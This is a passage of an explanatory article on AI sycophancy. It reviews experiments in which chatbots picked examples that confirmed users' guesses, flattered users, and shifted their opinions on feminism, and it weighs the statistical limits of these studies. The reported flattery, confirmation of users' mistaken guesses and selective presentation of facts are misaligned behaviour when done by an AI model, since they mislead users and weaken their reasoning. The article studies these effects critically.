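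The argument assumes only that the user has a false belief about how the chatbot chooses its examples, not that he is vain or prone to wishful thinking. If he knew that it would find an example to fit whatever he said, he would learn nothing from 8-10-12 and stay at 60%. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model, in which even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable to "delusional spiraling", as each validation leads to a bolder claim for the AI to validate.

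Batista and Griffiths then gave the puzzle to 557 people, who worked on it with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
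| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people who used the one meant to confirm their guesses, and people who saw random sequences found it five times as often. In another group, the chatbot praised people enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

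Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The difference between contradicting and confirming people's guesses, 14.1% against 8.4%, could easily be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths call the ordinary and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent in how many people found the rule, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, twice the ordinary chatbot's success rate. More people also dropped out before the final confidence rating when the sequences were random. The gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is too large for these problems to explain.

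The experiment doesn't show why the ordinary chatbot chose confirming examples. Training on approval may have caused this, or the chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify that guess. The task was also abstract and took most people about five minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about beliefs that people have held for years.

### Users who notice, and influence without agreement

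Some users recognise flattery and dislike it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one person complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation. MacStories reports that users noticed the model agreeing with them even where an assistant should have pushed back. These complaints show that people can spot crude flattery, but not how often they miss it, because people who didn't notice it had no reason to post.

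Recognising flattery may not stop users from rewarding it. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which flattery from a computer put people in a better mood and led them to rate the computer more highly, even when they knew the praise was insincere. If such ratings become a reward signal, they will favour flattery that the raters themselves don't believe.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, offer stronger evidence against the idea that agreement moves opinions. In their experiment with 616 people in Britain, most participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The model argued for one side or the other, or had no assigned position. A control group only recorded their views.

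The model moved people's opinions by up to about one point on an 11-point scale, towards whichever side it argued for. When it had no assigned position, it still moved them 0.4 points towards "not far enough", so it wasn't simply agreeing with each person. Sycophantic conversations changed opinions no more than others did, but people in them felt the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive.

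This finding is limited because only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy, which left few to compare. The data are still compatible with an effect of half a point in either direction. Frantzi and colleagues didn't assign sycophancy at random. They also counted disagreement as sycophancy when it was too gentle to challenge the user's position. A model could therefore flatter a person while arguing against his opinion, which is different from pandering.

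This may be why the experiments seem to conflict. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes to one-sided facts. Frantzi and colleagues found that the model's position changed opinions, while its sycophancy mainly changed how the conversation felt. Both results suggest that users should worry more about which facts the assistant leaves out than about compliments.

### When agreement is useful

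Agreement is often the right response. A person who blames himself for a quarrel he didn't cause needs to hear that he did nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats would have told him the opposite. Batista and Griffiths point out that in creative work, matching what the user has in mind is often correct. A novelist who asks for a scene in the style of her earlier chapters, for example, wants the assistant to follow that style rather than evaluate it.

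Emotional support doesn't require endorsing a belief. Du and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from empathy, which includes understanding another person's situation and acknowledging their feelings. An assistant can tell someone that being left out of a wedding must hurt without agreeing that the couple did it out of spite.

In one experiment with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the replies separately from whether they took the person's side, writing each reply in either a friendly, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. The friendly style had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends. An assistant could therefore probably be kind to users without making them more stubborn, as long as it also told them when they were wrong.
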